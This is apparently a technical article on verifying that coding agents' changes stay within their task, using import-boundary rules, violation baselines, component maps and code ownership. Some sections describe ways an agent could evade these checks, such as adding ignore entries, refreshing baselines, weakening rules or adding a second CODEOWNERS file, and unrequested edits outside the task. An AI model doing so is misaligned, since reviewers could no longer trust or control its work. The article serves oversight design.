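| No dependencies on the old package `pkg/og/` | 21 | 21 |

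The MUI rule is a goal that the team is working towards. An agent that adds an MUI import goes against that work, and a reviewer would probably want to know. A 108th import of `encoding/json` is less informative, because it matches the surrounding code. The `encoding/json` rule was in the agent's instructions, so adding the import may still be a failure to follow them, but it's poor evidence that the agent left its task. A goal rule can also lead to tasks, such as removing MUI, which requires edits wherever the project uses it and may cross many components.

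Ghimire and Damian suggest that a context file should state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. In practice, a check on agents would mark each rule as a fact or a goal and count only new violations of the goals.

Descriptions of file and folder locations were more accurate than the rules. The same projects' context files mentioned 41,090 folders and files, and Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of these mentions were wrong. When someone moved or deleted a correctly described path, its entry in the context file was corrected or removed in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit as the code change. This is encouraging for checking component crossings, which depends on the map and not on the rules. But a path can exist without being a sensible component, and checking that `shop/billing/` exists doesn't show that everything inside it concerns billing.

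### How few projects have checkable rules

The 115 projects with a checkable rule are 3.4% of the sample, and they average 1.6 rules each. One or two rules usually cover a single boundary, so most edits even in these projects would have no rule to break. Someone labeling agents' changes across thousands of open-source projects, using only the rules in context files, would have no rule to check in about 97% of the projects.

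That figure doesn't count a project as having boundary rules if it keeps them only in an import-linter or ESLint configuration, however thorough they are, because Ghimire and Damian looked for rules in sentences. Their keyword filter may also have missed rules in other forms, such as a diagram of layers. About half of the sentences that stated a rule couldn't be checked, for example because they named a part of the system that doesn't match any folder.

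The 18% probably doesn't carry over to linter rules either. If a failed rule stops the build, a team has to fix the code or record an exception before anyone can merge further work, so any remaining violations are recorded as exceptions. A clean result from such a project is weak evidence that the code follows the rules until someone has counted the exceptions. Automatic checks also seem to be uncommon. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 395 developers who described their architecture documents as mostly incomplete, informal and outdated, and who seldom checked code against them at all.

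### Packwerk at Shopify

Shopify's experience with Packwerk, its checker for Ruby on Rails, shows what an audit can find in a company that took its boundaries seriously. In 2017, Shopify sorted its main application into folders named after areas of commerce, such as orders and checkout. When it released Packwerk in 2020, the application had 48 packages and 30 boundary enforcements, and the check ran on every proposed change. Old violations went into a list that developers were supposed to shorten over time. In the launch post, Shopify warned that adding to the list would defeat the purpose, but recommended doing so when there was no established pattern for writing the dependency in the right direction.

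By January 2024 the hopes had faded. *A Packwerk Retrospective* (McGibbon and Salzberg, 2024) describes enormous lists of violations for every component, which grew with each new feature. Developers could remove some violations, but the fixes often felt unnatural and more complicated than the code they replaced.

The main reason was that developers had grouped code into packages by name, and the names often had little to do with how the code ran. One database model held "shop billing settings", and developers had put it in the billing package because of its name. But it also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent, and the application needs that information to handle any request to any shop. The team eventually moved the model to the bottom of the dependency graph, where all other code could use it.

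Before that move, an agent working on an unrelated part of the application might have needed the fraud flag. Reading the flag would have counted as a dependency on billing, and correcting how the model stored it would have counted as crossing into the billing component. The task could have required both, and the agent could not have prevented the false alarm by being more careful, because the mistake was in the map.

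A component can also be too broad. Shopify's checkout component held both the code that customers use to pay for an order and the pages where merchants change their checkout settings. If an agent working on payment had rewritten the settings pages, a check for crossings between components would have found nothing. Shopify later let one component hold several packages, so that teams could keep their areas of commerce while the packages followed the way the code ran. A checker for task scope probably needs both levels, because people usually describe tasks in terms of commerce ("the checkout settings page shows the wrong currency"), even where those terms are a poor way to divide up dependencies.

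The team also set out to bring one package to zero violations. They chose the lowest layer, which by definition should depend on nothing, and moved its most essential parts into a new package called Platform Essentials. After many months of work, they found that Packwerk didn't clear its list of old violations once a package had none left. Nobody had reported this bug in the years since Packwerk's release, so McGibbon and Salzberg concluded that they were probably the first users to work through an entire list.

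Then they tried to start the application with only that package loaded, and it failed because setup files and code that Packwerk didn't track still depended on other parts of the application. After they fixed those dependencies, running the package's tests in isolation exposed further problems. The package had no reported violations but still depended on much of the application, so an agent working in it could have broken code elsewhere without the checker reporting anything.

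Shopify had discussed removing Packwerk from the application, but found it useful for blocking new dependencies in the bottom layer, where the correct position in the graph was obvious and didn't have to be guessed from a name. The company still maintains the tool, and RubyGems' *packwerk 3.3.0* (2026) lists a new version from May 6, 2026. We can't tell from a release how much Shopify's own application relies on Packwerk, and the retrospective already described it as less central than before.

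### Whether anyone fixes the breaks

Shopify's growing lists are not unusual. *Towards Automated Identification of Violation Symptoms of Architecture Erosion* (2023) summarizes a study in which Brunet and colleagues followed four open-source systems through 19 versions, two weeks apart. Violations tended to increase as the systems grew, and a few parts of the code caused most of them. Some violations came back after developers removed them. A checker that compares only two versions would report a returning violation as new, although the agent might just have restored an older design.

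*Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in architecture reconciliation* (Buckley, Ali and colleagues, 2015) provides the closest look at what professionals do with a list of violations. The study covered five commercial systems at four financial companies, ranging from 38,000 to 2.2 million lines of code. For each system, someone who knew it well, usually its architect, built a reflexion model with a tool that showed violations as soon as they assigned code to a box. The researchers came back four to seven months later to ask what had changed.

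None of the five architects had removed more than half of the violations, and two had removed none. None planned to deal with the rest. Three had changed the model to permit what the code did. Only one had changed any code, redirecting a small group of calls to an existing interface because the violation particularly offended him.

Architects often had good reasons for changing the model. One raised the violations with the developers, who said the system would become too slow if they didn't bypass the interfaces. He agreed and added the dependency to the model. Another accepted a widespread dependency because it didn't harm the design and would take a lot of work to remove. Others lacked the time or prioritized new features.

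Some apparent violations were false. Three of the five people assigned code to the wrong box during their sessions because of a misleading class or package name, as happened with Shopify's billing settings. In two of those cases, correcting the assignment removed a violation. One arrow representing 1,151 dependencies looked like a serious breach, but the architect inspected it after the session and decided it was not a violation.

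These sessions were one-off reviews of old systems and involved only five people. Repetition alone doesn't seem to help. Buckley and colleagues describe an earlier study at IBM in which researchers reported violations every four or five months for two years, and the developers removed none because of those reports. Companies that made the check part of their routine got better results. One industrial partner adopted a formal process for removing inconsistencies, and the number of them fell over the product's life. Ghimire and Damian cite another case in which the check ran automatically on each change and developers fixed what it found before every release.

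The history of fixes shows how much an agent's break of a rule matters to the people who own the code. If they have fixed nine of the last ten breaks, they would probably reject a new one in review. If they have fixed none, labeling the agent's change as bad would contradict their own behavior. A team can also resolve a break by changing the rule instead of the code. Suppose a checker flags change D, and a month later the team decides to permit its import of `web`. The verdict on D then flips, even though the change is the same. Anyone who stores such verdicts as training data should therefore store the version of the rules with them and expect to recompute some.

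### Mining rules from version history

The architect of a project without rules can write some, but this takes effort. Maffort, Valente and colleagues recall in *Mining Architectural Violations from Version History* (2015) that they needed 50 constraints to describe just part of one large system. They instead tried to find likely violations from the code and its version history. They assumed that violations are rare in a reasonably healthy project and that developers tend to remove them.

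Their tool, ArchLint, still needs a map of components, which the architect writes as patterns on package or class names. It then looks for four patterns:

- a class lacks a dependency that most classes in its component have, and developers have often added that dependency to other classes later;
- a few classes in a component use a module that mostly serves another component, and developers have removed such uses before;
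- a few classes in a component use one particular class in a certain way, and developers have removed such uses before;
- two components depend on each other, but far more in one direction than in the other.

The last pattern is the simplest. Let n(x, y) be the number of references from component x to component y. The share that runs from x to y is

w(x, y) = n(x, y) / (n(x, y) + n(y, x)).

If w is below one half, ArchLint treats the references from x to y as suspicious, subject to a minimum that the user can lower. In a Brazilian university's administrative system, the service layer referred to the persistence layer (the code that stores data) 320 times, and the persistence layer referred back 75 times. For the references back, w is 75/(320 + 75), or 0.19. The system's architect confirmed that all 75 were violations. In `shop`, if `web` had 95 imports of `orders` and `orders` had 5 of `web`,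 w would be 0.05 for the imports of `web`, which would suggest the rule that change D breaks.

Maffort and colleagues tested the tool on the university system, on a management system for Brazilian government institutions, and on the open-source search library Lucene. The architects of the first two systems judged every warning they received. For Lucene, the team used a model that other researchers had drawn up in place of an architect's judgment. The table gives the number of warnings and the precision, which is the share of warnings that were real violations.

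| Pattern | University system | Government system | Lucene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing dependency | 87% of 128 | 82% of 112 | no warnings |
| Rare use of another component's module | 100% of 92 | no warnings | 55% of 168 |
| Rare use of one class | 34% of 325 | 18% of 119 | 8% of 114 |
| Minority direction between components | 100% of 75 | 75% of 48 | 99% of 164 |
| All patterns | 63% of 620 | 54% of 279 | 59% of 446 |

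The overall figures combine patterns that differed greatly in accuracy. Across the three systems, about 95% of the warnings about minority directions were right, compared with about 25% of those about rare uses of one class. The direction test also needs only the dependency graph that any boundary checker already builds, and no history. A team starting from nothing should probably begin with that test.

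The patterns that do use history depend heavily on how much is available. With the same settings, Maffort and colleagues found 26 missing dependencies in the university system using its full history of about four years, but only three after discarding the first year. Developers had made most of the corrections that revealed these problems early on, while they were still learning the architecture. The tool would have little evidence to use in a young project or one whose early history is lost.

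Rules inferred from a project's version history can also be wrong. In the university system, many classes gained a link to an auditing service after the team introduced it. ArchLint mistook this planned change for a series of corrections and inferred that every class of that kind needed the link. It then flagged the class that stores the list of Brazilian states, which hardly ever changes and needs no audit.

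The method works worst where violations are common. In Lucene, 81 forbidden dependencies between the search and storage components involved 32% of the storage classes, and developers had removed only 6% of such dependencies. ArchLint missed them because they looked normal. *Detecting Architectural Violations using Version History* reports a better result from an earlier test on a university's administrative system, where the method found 92% of the existing forbidden dependencies with a precision of 67%. It seems able to find that many only when a project mostly follows its intended structure. If agents wrote much of the recent code, the mined patterns will also include their habits.

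Other projects take rules from text that developers have written. Ghimire and Damian mention that Lucena and colleagues used language models to turn design rules from pull requests and issues into executable tests, and that ContextCov generates checks from agents' instruction files. Because someone wrote these rules down, a reviewer can look up what the author meant, which isn't possible with a statistical pattern.

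A mined pattern is best checked with the architect before the team enforces it, because about four in ten of the warnings in these three systems were false. For example, the team can ask whether `orders` may ever import `web`. If the architect says no, the team can add the rule to its checker and audit it like any other rule.

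## Turning a whole-project check into a check on one change

Even after an audit, a boundary checker's result describes the whole project. Suppose three old files in `orders` already import `web`. The layers rule then fails on change A, which only moves the rounding, and on change D, which adds a forbidden import. It would fail even if the agent had changed nothing. In the projects that Ghimire and Damian studied, 906 imports seemed to break 54 of the 184 rules in early 2026. Those 54 rules would fail whatever an agent did, unless it cleaned up every old import that broke them, so a plain pass or fail on them can't be used to judge the agent. A program has to subtract the breaks that existed before the agent's change.

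### How tools set old breaks aside

Most tools do the subtraction with a baseline. ArchTest, a library for the language Elixir, computes

new breaks = current breaks − baseline.

If a rule has 47 old breaks and a change adds one more, the tool fails the change because of the 48th and ignores the rest. The result depends on when two breaks count as the same one, and tools differ on this:

| Tool | Where the old breaks are | What identifies a break |
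|---|---|---|
| ArchUnit | a text file for each frozen rule | the failure message, without line numbers |
| import-linter | the `ignore_imports` list in the contract | importing module, imported module |
| dependency-cruiser | a file of known violations | rule, importing file, imported file, and the cycle if there is one |
| Packwerk | a `package_todo.yml` file in each package | the constant and the file that refers to it |

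In ArchUnit, a developer wraps a rule in `FreezingArchRule.freeze(...)`. The first run stores all current violations, and later runs report only new ones. The GitHub proposal *Provide a way to store all current violations of a rule*, which brought this feature to ArchUnit, explains that line numbers are ignored so that adding a line at the top of a 500-line class doesn't affect a known violation in line 490. But the violation message also contains method names and parameter types, so adding a parameter to an offending method can make its old violation look new. One ArchUnit user reported that a frozen cycle rule failed after they had only added a method to a class in the stored violations.

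dependency-cruiser has a command, `depcruise-baseline`, that writes the list. On later runs the tool finds each known violation and changes its severity to `ignore`, as Code Climate's copy of *src/enrich/soften-known-violations.mjs*, part of the tool's source code, shows. It compares files, whereas ArchUnit compares methods. If an agent adds a second method that calls the same forbidden helper from the same class, ArchUnit reports a new break. The equivalent edit in JavaScript adds no import, and dependency-cruiser reports nothing.

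import-linter's exceptions sit among the rules themselves, and they also affect chains. The tool leaves an ignored import out of the dependency graph, so an exception for `shop.orders.totals -> shop.utils` would hide every later chain that runs through that import. Packwerk generates its lists, which lets a team "declare bankruptcy", in McGibbon and Salzberg's phrase, and concentrate on preventing new breaks.

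The browser project Chromium keeps its rules in files called `DEPS`. A `!` before a path means that code may depend on that path for now, though the team intends to remove the dependency. Chromium's automated builds accept all such dependencies, but a check that runs before a developer submits a change warns if the change adds a new one, except in Java files. This is closer to what someone reviewing an agent's work needs, because the check applies to the change and nobody has to keep a list up to date.

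### Baselines at GitLab and Apache Flink

GitLab's *Frontend package boundaries* treats each top-level folder of the company's JavaScript code as a package and sorts them into three kinds. Shared-layer packages may import only each other. Features, such as `ci` and `boards`, may import the shared layer and other features. Entrypoints, which wire everything together, may import anything, but nothing may import them. Two dependency-cruiser rules enforce these limits whenever a developer pushes code and again in the automated build.

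GitLab keeps one baseline per rule, and each entry names a single file. That is probably the importing file, in which case a listed file can add a second forbidden import and still pass. Agents working in old code would then have more freedom than agents working in clean code, regardless of their tasks. The automated build also never reports the total number of violations. To see it, a developer has to run the check with `REVEAL_DEPS_TODO=1`, which ignores the baselines.

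Apache Flink, an open-source system for processing data streams, freezes its ArchUnit rules. According to Apache Flink's *flink-architecture-tests*, the tests can fail because a change added a violation or because it fixed an old one. ArchUnit normally deletes fixed violations from its store, but the command that Flink's developers give for reproducing failures forbids updates to the store. A fix then makes the test fail until somebody commits a corrected store.

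Nuyanzin, in *Archunit violations started to fail in test_misc*, reports a case of this kind. A change deleted the line `checkArgument(fileLength > 0L);`, but the store still listed it as a violation, so every build failed from then on. A program that treated a failed check as a sign of overreach would have flagged the change that removed the violation and every unrelated change after it. Another failure on Apache Flink's issue tracker came from running the tests with Java 21, which the project's version of ArchUnit didn't support. The error was again a refused update to the store, probably because ArchUnit treated violations it could no longer read as fixed.

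Flink's stores are also hard to review. ArchUnit ignores line numbers when it compares violations but writes them into the file, so refreshing the store changes many entries for violations that have only moved. In a diff that echauchot commented on, one entry changed only in its line number, from 343 to 349. Another issue on Flink's tracker describes reviewers struggling to tell meaningful changes from shifted lines. An agent's new violation could easily go unnoticed among these changes.

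### Comparing the code before and after

Version control keeps the code from before the change, so a program can work out the old breaks itself instead of relying on a stored list:

```
start = the commit that the agent began from
end   = the same project with the agent's change

rules, map, baseline = read_configuration(start)

before = import_graph(start)
after  = import_graph(end)
after  = restore_old_names(after, renamed_files(start, end))

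added   = after - before         # pairs (importer, target)
removed = before - after
moved   = pairs (u, v) in added that match a pair (w, v) in removed,
          where u and w belong to the same component

for (u, v) in added - moved:

    # direct breaks
    for each rule that forbids u -> v:
        report NEW BREAK (rule, u, v)
        note "returning" if the baseline lists it

    # indirect breaks
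    for each component pair (x, y) that a chain rule forbids:
        if x reaches u and v reaches y in after,
           by a chain of two or more imports
           whose middle modules are outside the layers:
            report NEW CHAIN (x, y), with u -> v as the added import
            note "new route" if x already reached y in before

# dependencies that the rules allow
for (x, y) in component_pairs(after) - component_pairs(before):
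    if no rule forbids x -> y:
        report NEW DEPENDENCY (x, y)

if the rules, map or baseline differ between start and end:
    report CHECK EDITED
```

For the `shop` with three old imports of `web`, the set `added` is empty for changes A and B, so both pass. For C it contains one import, from `billing` to `orders`, and for D it contains one from `orders` to `web`. The old imports are not in `added` because they are in both graphs.

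The starting commit has to be the one where the agent's branch began, not the newest commit on the main branch. If a colleague removed a forbidden import from the main branch after the branch began, the agent's copy still contains it, and a comparison with the newest commit would make it look as if the agent had added it.

The program identifies a break by the rule, the importer and the target. It can print the line number to help the reviewer, but shouldn't use it for matching. Renaming a file changes the importer or the target, so old breaks can look new. ArchTest counts the breaks of a renamed module as new by design, so that the new name doesn't inherit the old exemption. That is a sensible way to put pressure on a team, but an agent whose task was to rename a file would be blamed for old breaks. danger-packwerk is a bot that comments on Packwerk violations in pull requests. Its *Class*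 documentation notes that most pull requests add fewer than ten violations, but renaming something widely used can change hundreds, so the bot stops after five comments. Restoring the old names before the comparison keeps old breaks from being counted as new, and also lets the old rules apply if the agent has renamed a whole component.

Moved code is similar. If an agent splits `totals.py` in two and an old import of `web` ends up in the second file, the pair of modules is new even though the dependency is old. Ghimire and Damian followed renamed files and didn't count an import as new if the same commit removed it elsewhere. The procedure above is a little stricter. It also requires both files to be in the same component, because moving a forbidden import from `billing` to `orders` gives `orders` a dependency it didn't have. Each removed import should offset only one added import, or an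 agent could remove one and add five without the check reporting any of them. This allowance doesn't apply to modules outside the map, because moving an import between unlisted modules can create a chain that didn't exist.

The stored baseline is still useful for recognizing breaks that return after being fixed. If somebody fixes a break but leaves its entry in the baseline, a tool that subtracts the baseline from its results won't report the break when an agent adds it again. The procedure reports it and notes that it has come back.

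Some rules need extra steps. For a rule against cycles, an added dependency from x to y completes a cycle if y already depends on x, directly or indirectly. A rule that requires an import can break when the agent removes one or adds a file, so the program has to compare the tool's full reports from before and after. The program should also stop if the number of modules it can read drops sharply, because a version problem like Flink's would otherwise produce two empty graphs and no new breaks. With ArchUnit, both versions of the project have to compile, which roughly doubles the computation needed for the check.

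Ghimire and Damian found their 14 new violations with the direct part of this method. Their program flagged 30 commits, so more than half of its reports were false alarms. They also read 100 unflagged commits and found no missed violations. One of the confirmed agent-assisted violations imported a GUI toolkit into a layer that wasn't supposed to use it, much as change D does in `orders`.

### When the tool names a component the agent never edited

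Indirect imports make it harder to find the responsible edit. In the earlier example, `orders` already imported the unlisted module `shop.utils`, and an agent made `utils` import `web`. If the new import is the price formatter, import-linter prints roughly this:

```
shop.orders is not allowed to import shop.web:

-   shop.orders.totals -> shop.utils (l.2)
    shop.utils -> shop.web.formatting (l.5)
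```

The output would be exactly the same if `utils` had always imported `web` and the agent had added the import of `utils` to `orders`. Nothing in the project's final state separates the two histories, so the program has to look at the graph from before the change:

| | Agent edited `utils` | Agent edited `orders` |
|---|---|---|
| Imports before | `orders` → `utils` | `utils` → `web` |
| Import the agent added | `utils` → `web` | `orders` → `utils` |
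| Component in the heading | `orders` | `orders` |
| File to show the reviewer | `shop/utils.py`, line 5 | `shop/orders/totals.py`, line 2 |

Every new chain contains at least one import that the agent added, because a chain made only of old imports would have existed before the change. For each added import u → v, the program checks whether the lower component can reach u and whether v can reach the higher component. In the left column, u is `shop.utils` and v is `shop.web.formatting`. `orders` reaches `shop.utils` in one step, and `shop.web.formatting` is already in `web`, so the import in `shop/utils.py` completed the chain.

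Deleting an added import to see whether the break disappears fails when an agent adds two routes. Suppose `orders` imports both `utils` and `helpers`, and the agent makes each of them import `web`. Deleting either new import leaves the other route open, so this test would miss both imports, which the search finds. If the agent instead added every import in a single chain, the search lists them all, and the reviewer can decide which one was the mistake.

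A common shortcut is to report only violations in files that the change edited. ts-archunit's CLI offers this for TypeScript through its `--changed` option. If a tool assigns the chain to `orders` and the agent edited only `utils`, the filter discards the report. If the agent fixes a typing error in an old file full of violations, the filter still reports all of those violations unless a baseline removes them.

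Comparing the text of two reports is also unreliable. Import Linter searches for the shortest chains, according to its release notes. If `orders` already reached `web` through four modules and an agent adds a route through only one, the report changes even though `orders` was already breaking the rule. The procedure marks this as a new route. A reviewer will probably care less about it than about the first connection between two components.

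Indirect breaks often come from edits that stayed within the task. An agent asked to add price labels to `utils` may have edited only that module, as the task required, without knowing that `orders` used it. The team still has a structural problem to fix, but the word `orders` in the report doesn't mean that the agent edited the order code.

### New dependencies that the rules allow

The program can also use the two graphs to list pairs of components that have become connected without breaking a rule. In `shop`, the layers contract allows nine pairs. Suppose seven are in use: every other component imports `common`, `web` imports `orders`, and `orders` imports `billing` and `catalog`. Only `web` → `billing` and `web` → `catalog` are unused. If an agent fixes the order total by having a page in `web` call the rounding code in `billing`, every boundary rule passes, but the program reports that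 `web` now depends on `billing`.

The reviewer learns from this that later changes to `billing` can break `web`, and that the agent's solution uses a part of the project that this code hadn't used before. The second point may be a reason to read the change more closely, but it doesn't show that the agent edited `billing`. The agent may simply have reused existing code instead of writing its own.

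This output is most useful where the rules are permissive. Any GitLab feature may import any other, so an agent fixing a bug in `boards` can make it depend on `ci` without breaking a rule. A project with 50 features would have 2,450 permitted pairs of this kind, and the output lists the ones a change has started to use. The list is only reliable if each folder is mapped to the right package. GitLab keeps the code for its free and paid editions in separate folder trees, and the two `ci` folders count as one package. A program that went by folder alone would report a new import between them as a new dependency between features.

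Many new pairs are routine. A new component has to depend on something, and a component like `common` exists for others to use. Some tasks, such as "show the invoice status on the order page", require a connection between components.

Chromium's experience suggests that most cases are routine. Its developers used to need approval from an owner of a directory before permitting a new dependency on it. Grieve (2024), in *PSA*, told other Chromium developers that this sometimes made sense but was more commonly "just a rubber stamp review". By the end of November 2024, Chromium no longer required the approval by default, and directories had to opt in to keep it. Four had done so within five days of the announcement.

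A team checking agents could do the same and name the few components, perhaps those that handle payments or passwords, where any new dependency on them should be reviewed. Another Chromium developer, Adam Rice, pointed out that under the plan, permission to use a parent folder might also cover a protected folder inside it. In the final version it doesn't, and a developer has to list the protected folder separately. A check on agents would have the same gap if a sensitive package sat inside a component that everybody already used. Grieve's remark is about whether owners objected to a dependency, not whether a task needed it, so it supports using new pairs to decide what to read first but not treating them as evidence of overreach.

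### Changes that edit the check

An agent can also make a failing check pass by editing the check. It could add a line to `ignore_imports`, lower a rule's severity from `error` to `warn`, or move a file to another component in the map. In a Java project, it could create `archunit_ignore_patterns.txt` with one pattern per line. ArchUnit ignores every violation whose message matches one of these patterns, so a single broad pattern can silence several rules.

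The easiest way to get a new violation past the check is to refresh the baseline, and projects often document how. Under Flink's instructions, developers should avoid new violations "at all costs", but they can record one by switching on `freeze.refreeze`, rerunning the tests and switching the setting off again. The only trace of this in the finished change is the new entries in the store. Developers using Package Protections, an add-on for Packwerk, can likewise allow a new violation by running one documented command and committing the result. An agent told to get the build passing can find these steps in the project and follow them without intending to deceive anyone.

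Counting the entries in a baseline doesn't reliably reveal a new violation. ArchTest uses the same command to create a baseline and to shrink it after a cleanup, and each time it records whatever violations exist. If an agent fixes one of 47 old violations, adds another and runs the command, the list still has 47 entries. GitLab's script for regenerating baselines reads the current rules to keep the baselines consistent with them. But if an agent weakens a rule and then runs the script, the new baseline will match the weaker rule.

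The program therefore reads its rules, map and baseline from the starting commit. Change D breaks that commit's layers rule, whatever exceptions its agent adds later. If the program used the final commit's rules, an agent could change the rules used to check its own work.

The old rules will sometimes be too strict, because changing a rule can be part of the task. If a developer asks an agent to let `billing` use the rounding code in `orders` and to update the contract, the check against the old contract will fail on an import the developer requested. Running the check again with the new rules and showing both results helps. If an import fails under the old rules but passes under the new ones, the reviewer can see that approving the change also means approving the new rule.

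The report should list any edit to the check on its own line, even if no import has changed. Configuration files usually belong to no component, so a check for component crossings would miss edits to them. Some of these edits are large but harmless. For example, after modifying one of the rules for its test code, Apache Flink's developers delete all the stores for those rules and regenerate them. But an agent fixing a rounding error rarely has a reason to change the list of exceptions. If it adds an entry, the reviewer should look at that entry before reading the rest of the change.

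## Deciding which components a task involves

Reading the rules from the starting commit stops an agent from loosening its own check, but change B, which includes an unrequested cache rewrite in `catalog`, passes even with the rules unchanged. To catch it, a program needs a complete map from files to components, and the configuration behind the boundary rules supplies only part of that map. The program also needs a new estimate, for each task, of which components the task involves.

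### The component map

A component map assigns each file to exactly one component. If a file belonged to two components and the task involved only one of them, a reviewer couldn't tell whether an edit to that file was outside the task. *Quantifying the Encapsulation of Implemented Software Architectures* (Bouwers, van Deursen and Visser, 2014) also defines components so that they don't overlap.

The simplest source of component definitions is the list of layers in an import-linter contract. The contract for `shop` lists five modules, including `orders`, so everything under `shop/orders/` belongs to the `orders` component. Such a list leaves out tests, documentation and scripts, because import-linter can check the contract without assigning them to a layer.

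In a Packwerk project, each package has a `package.yml`, and a source file belongs to the package whose `package.yml` is nearest above it in the folder tree. The payroll company Gusto had to rearrange its folders before this rule gave sensible components. Gusto's *Laying the Cultural and Technical Foundation for Big Rails* describes the usual Rails layout, where payroll code is spread over `models/payroll`, `views/payroll` and `controllers/payroll`. If the outer folders had been the components, an ordinary payroll change would have involved three of them. Gusto moved the code into one folder per business area, such as `packs/payroll`, and gave each of these packs a single owning team.

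Build targets are a third source. A Bazel target lists its source files under `srcs`, so the build files already map files to names. Phoebe, a startup whose developers use coding agents every day, uses target names in a rule that its voice service must not depend on its database libraries. According to Phoebe's *Enforcing Architecture in an Agent-Driven Codebase*, one developer did most of the work to move the backend services to Bazel in under two weeks, though the codebase was still fairly small. Targets are often smaller than components, and two targets can list the same file, so a team has to group the targets and resolve the overlaps.

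Some projects record the component in a separate field. Firefox's build files have a `BUG_COMPONENT` setting, which Mozilla's *Files Metadata* uses to link file name patterns to components in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker. Debian's *moz.build*, a copy of one of these build files, first assigns everything in its folder to "Core: General" and then lists exceptions. The `profiler` and `performance` folders both belong to the Gecko Profiler component, while a single script in another folder has its own entry. A program that went by folder names would get all of these wrong. It should also give less weight to the "General" component, since a file may be there only because nobody has sorted it.

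A component can also be too broad, as Shopify's checkout component was. Kouroshfar, Mirakhorli and colleagues found in *A Study on the Role of Software Architecture* that nearly 65% of the files of Camel, an open-source integration framework, were in one top-level package. Defining components one folder level deeper helps here, but ordinary work then crosses more boundaries.

### Unassigned and shared files

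Most maps have gaps, and tools exist to find them. Validation in CodeOwnership, a Ruby tool from Gusto, fails if a file has no owner or if two mechanisms assign one. Teams can put files they haven't sorted yet on a list of exceptions. A similar check in Firefox's source code prints an error for each file without a Bugzilla component. For projects that list owners in a `CODEOWNERS` file, a command-line tool on pkg.go.dev prints the files that have none. In that tool's example, the only unowned file is `CODEOWNERS` itself, the file an agent would edit to change ownership.

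Until the map is complete, the program should report unassigned files as a separate group. If it ignored them, an agent could create `shop/rounding/` and put any amount of code there unnoticed. Counting them as crossings would treat a gap in the map as the agent's fault.

Many unrelated tasks have to edit the same shared files, such as the changelog, the lockfile, and a central table of URLs. These files can go on a short list that the program prints but doesn't count. Fuchsia, a Google operating system, has similar rules for ownership, which give license and notice files the same owners wherever the files are. The list should not include a component like `common`, because an unrequested edit to code that everyone uses is more serious.

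Tests are the most frequent problem. In the SWE-bench Verified runs that Goel and colleagues studied, 81.5% of the agents' successful patches edited a test file. Making `tests` its own component in the map would flag all of those patches, mostly for work that reviewers want. It is better to group each test with the code it tests, so `tests/orders/` belongs to `orders`. Tests that run the whole application can go on the shared list.

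### Who could have authorized the edit

Ownership records identify someone who could have agreed to an edit. On GitHub, a `CODEOWNERS` file matches file name patterns to people or teams. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) explains that the site automatically requests their review when a pull request changes their files. Packwerk projects can list owners in `package.yml`, where rubyatscale's *code_ownership* shows an `owner` line directly below the settings that enforce boundaries.

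Suppose the orders team requested the rounding fix and another team owns `catalog`. Nobody on the orders team could have authorized change B's new cache, and the program can tell the reviewer whom to ask. If the orders team owned both components, the person who requested the fix could have wanted the new cache too, but that doesn't show that they asked for it. It therefore makes sense to put crossings into another team's components higher on the reviewer's list, but to keep crossings between one team's components on the list too.

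Comparing teams instead of components loses information. One team can own several of Gusto's packs, so the comparison would miss an edit that strayed from one of that team's packs to another. GitHub's sample file starts with a default owner for the whole project, and in a project with only that rule, no edit would ever cross from one team's code to another's. An owner can also approve an edit that was outside the task. The catalog team might be happy to have the new cache even if the rounding task didn't include it.

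Projects occasionally write down permission for one wide-ranging task. One of Fuchsia's owner files has a special entry for a large-scale change that moves platform components into a new assembly system. A program can read an entry like that and allow changes to the components it covers.

As with the boundary rules, the program should read the ownership file from the starting commit. GitHub's *About code owners* says that GitHub looks for the file in `.github/`, then in the project's root folder, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds. If a project keeps its file in the root folder, an agent could replace every owner by adding a second file in `.github/`, without touching the original.

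### Estimating the task components

The task components are the components that a task involves. They are estimated before anyone judges the agent's change, because a person or model who has already seen the rewritten cache can easily think of a reason why order totals would involve `catalog`.

We have little evidence on how accurate advance estimates of a task's components are. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) used finished solutions to measure how 2,487 benchmark tasks spread over files and directories. They note that a new request would require an estimate of the affected code, but they didn't evaluate such estimates.

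**The issue text** is available for almost every task, but people describe where they saw a problem, which may not be where the fault is. "The order page shows 3.00 instead of 3.01" points to `web`, although the faulty function is in `orders`. A language model that has the map and a short description of each component can suggest components the issue doesn't mention, but it is still guessing at the cause. The amount of detail also varies. Among the benchmarks that Shayanfar and colleagues compared, FEA-Bench supplies the names and signatures of the functions to write, while FeatBench supplies neither. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* that no issue description can locate a file that the fix will add.

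**Component labels** are easier for a program to use, particularly where the bug tracker and the map use the same component names, as at Mozilla. But a label is somebody's first guess, and a single label can't describe a task that needs two components. Developers may also have corrected the labels on old issues once they knew the cause, in which case a program tested on those issues would look more accurate than it would be on new ones.

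**A failing test** usually points to fewer components. For example, the path `tests/orders/test_totals.py` suggests that the task involves `orders`. The program could also record every component that runs during the test, but a test of the order page runs code from all five. Goel and colleagues make the same objection to measures based on test coverage, which treat code that the tests execute as code that the task requires. Failing tests are also often unavailable until someone has fixed the bug.

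**A stack trace**, the list of function calls in progress when a program failed, contains file names that the map can convert into components. Gusto's tool has a function that takes a trace and returns the responsible team, and Shopify automatically sorts errors in its main application by component. The trace shows where the program failed, which may be far from where it first went wrong, and a mistake that doesn't make the program fail, such as a rounding error, produces no trace. Inheritance can also make the trace point to the wrong component. If a class in `billing` inherits a method from `common`, the trace names the file in `common` even when the mistake is in how `billing` uses it. Shopify ran into this ambiguity when it tried to work out dependencies from logs of method calls.

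**The developer's own patch** exists only for finished work, so it is useful for training data but not for reviewing a new change. The program takes the components that the patch edited. This is probably the best of the five sources because it comes from someone who solved the problem, but it is only one possible solution. Shayanfar and colleagues compared the size of agents' successful patches with the developers'. Claude Opus 4.6 edited roughly as many files as the reference patch in 54% of its successful runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 17%. Opus tended to change more than the developers had on FeatBench and less on FeatureBench. Even when the counts match, the files may differ. A patch can also contain work unrelated to the issue, which makes the estimate too wide.

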